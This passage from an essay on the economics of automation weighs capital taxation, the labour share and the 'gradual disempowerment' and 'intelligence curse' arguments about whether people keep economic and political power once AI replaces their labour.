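| Tax revenue | 0 | 1.25 |
| What owners keep | 5 | 1.25 |

Even if the government hands all the revenue to workers, they end up with 3.75 instead of 5. The full loss takes a long time to arrive, because people have to run down three quarters of the capital first. Albrecht adds that co-operation between governments wouldn't prevent the loss. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but they could still spend their money instead of investing it.

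The objection is weaker once machines can work without people. In Trammell's equation for perfect substitutes, the wage doesn't depend on the number of machines, so a tax that discouraged people from building them would slow growth without cutting pay. Albrecht is writing about the decades before that point, when workers still rely on capital. His warning is sound for that period, because a government that taxed capital heavily could shrink the niche it wanted to support.

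He also considers a labour share of zero to be an extreme case. It requires capital to keep growing faster than labour forever, so the next machine must always earn enough to satisfy savers and cover its own loss of value. AI chips may lose 30% of their value a year, mostly because better ones come out. If savers want another 3%, the chips must earn 33% of their value a year. If returns ever fall below that, capital might settle at 70% or 80% of income, and labour would keep the rest.

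Obsolescence is a weaker obstacle to accumulation than it looks, though. A chip loses value because a new one does the same work for less money, so the rent that a given amount of computing must earn to repay its buyer also falls. Physical wear and scarce land are better reasons to expect accumulation to end. Albrecht's middle case, in which labour keeps 20% or 30% of a far larger economy, is still a real possibility, and most workers would do very well in it unless a few stars earned most of that income.

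### Would anyone still have to respect people's claims?

All these calculations assume that workers receive their wages, shareholders keep their shares and voters can still tax the rich. Ownership of a company or a house is often a database entry that protects the owner only as long as somebody enforces it. Economists can usually leave enforcement out because the law has been fairly stable in the countries they study, but those countries have also always needed their people.

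Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments had a reason to build schools and extend the vote because they depended on citizens for taxes, soldiers and labour. Companies have served consumers because consumers had money, which most of them earned by working. If machines replaced people in all these roles, elections and property law might survive on paper while governments and companies lost these reasons to serve people. This could happen without any AI seizing power.

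Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the more severe one, they can't meet basic needs in a society that looks wealthy. This could happen through competition for land and energy, or because producers lose interest in human customers whose share of spending has become tiny. It's doubtful that lost interest alone would be enough. Selling food to eight billion people who could still pay today's prices would be profitable even if they made up 0.1% of the market, so long as the land and energy needed to produce it hadn't become more expensive.

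The "intelligence curse" is a related argument, named after the resource curse that afflicts many countries with oil or minerals. A government funded by oil has little financial reason to educate its people, and one funded by taxes on AI companies would have even less. But oil states differ widely. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year. Each also had the same autocratic ruler for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Norway, which was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, saved the money in a fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

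Financial incentives therefore don't determine the outcome, and established democracies have the best chance of keeping AI income in public hands. Oman is a less comforting example than its numbers alone would suggest, because Eibl and Hertog trace such generosity to rulers' fear of revolt, and a government with robot soldiers and excellent surveillance would have less reason to fear one.

Trammell and Patel think democracy can outlast the need for labour. They argue that taxing the rich would become easier in one respect, since the economy would no longer depend on rewarding hard work. They also argue that people might keep some political power because they could still cause too much destruction to be ignored. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied in a comment on their essay that this capacity would threaten other people far more than it would threaten a state run on machines, and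 would give that state a reason to control its population more tightly. That seems right, so more depends on Trammell and Patel's other hope, that people will deliberately design institutions to keep power widely shared.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives a different reply, based on ownership. It finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing because people will by default keep owning capital that earns a large income after wages have ended, though these owners will be a small fraction of humanity. If the law continues to protect property, this is a good answer to the fear that humans as a group will lose everything, but it doesn't protect workers who own no shares. The commenter doubts that even humans as a group will be protected, because AI systems will know better than people which new kinds of asset are worth buying and may end up owning most of them.

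The timing is also uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment share the assumption that AI keeps improving without interruption. If progress stalled while some essential jobs still needed people, the people doing them would keep their bargaining power until progress resumed.

Even the demand for human work may be less secure than it is in the models, which hold people's tastes fixed. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to offer patience and affection that most people can't easily get from each other. Companies that sell artificial companions would profit from persuading customers that they don't need human ones. Heavy spending on persuasion could also weaken people's preference for human nurses.

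Workers in the niche might also have little power, even if they are well paid. Miners and dockers could once stop a whole economy by striking, which helped them win the vote and the welfare state. Under full automation, no bottleneck work depends on people, and the jobs safest from machines are supplementary ones. A strike by portrait painters, footballers and baristas would not stop the power stations or chip factories.
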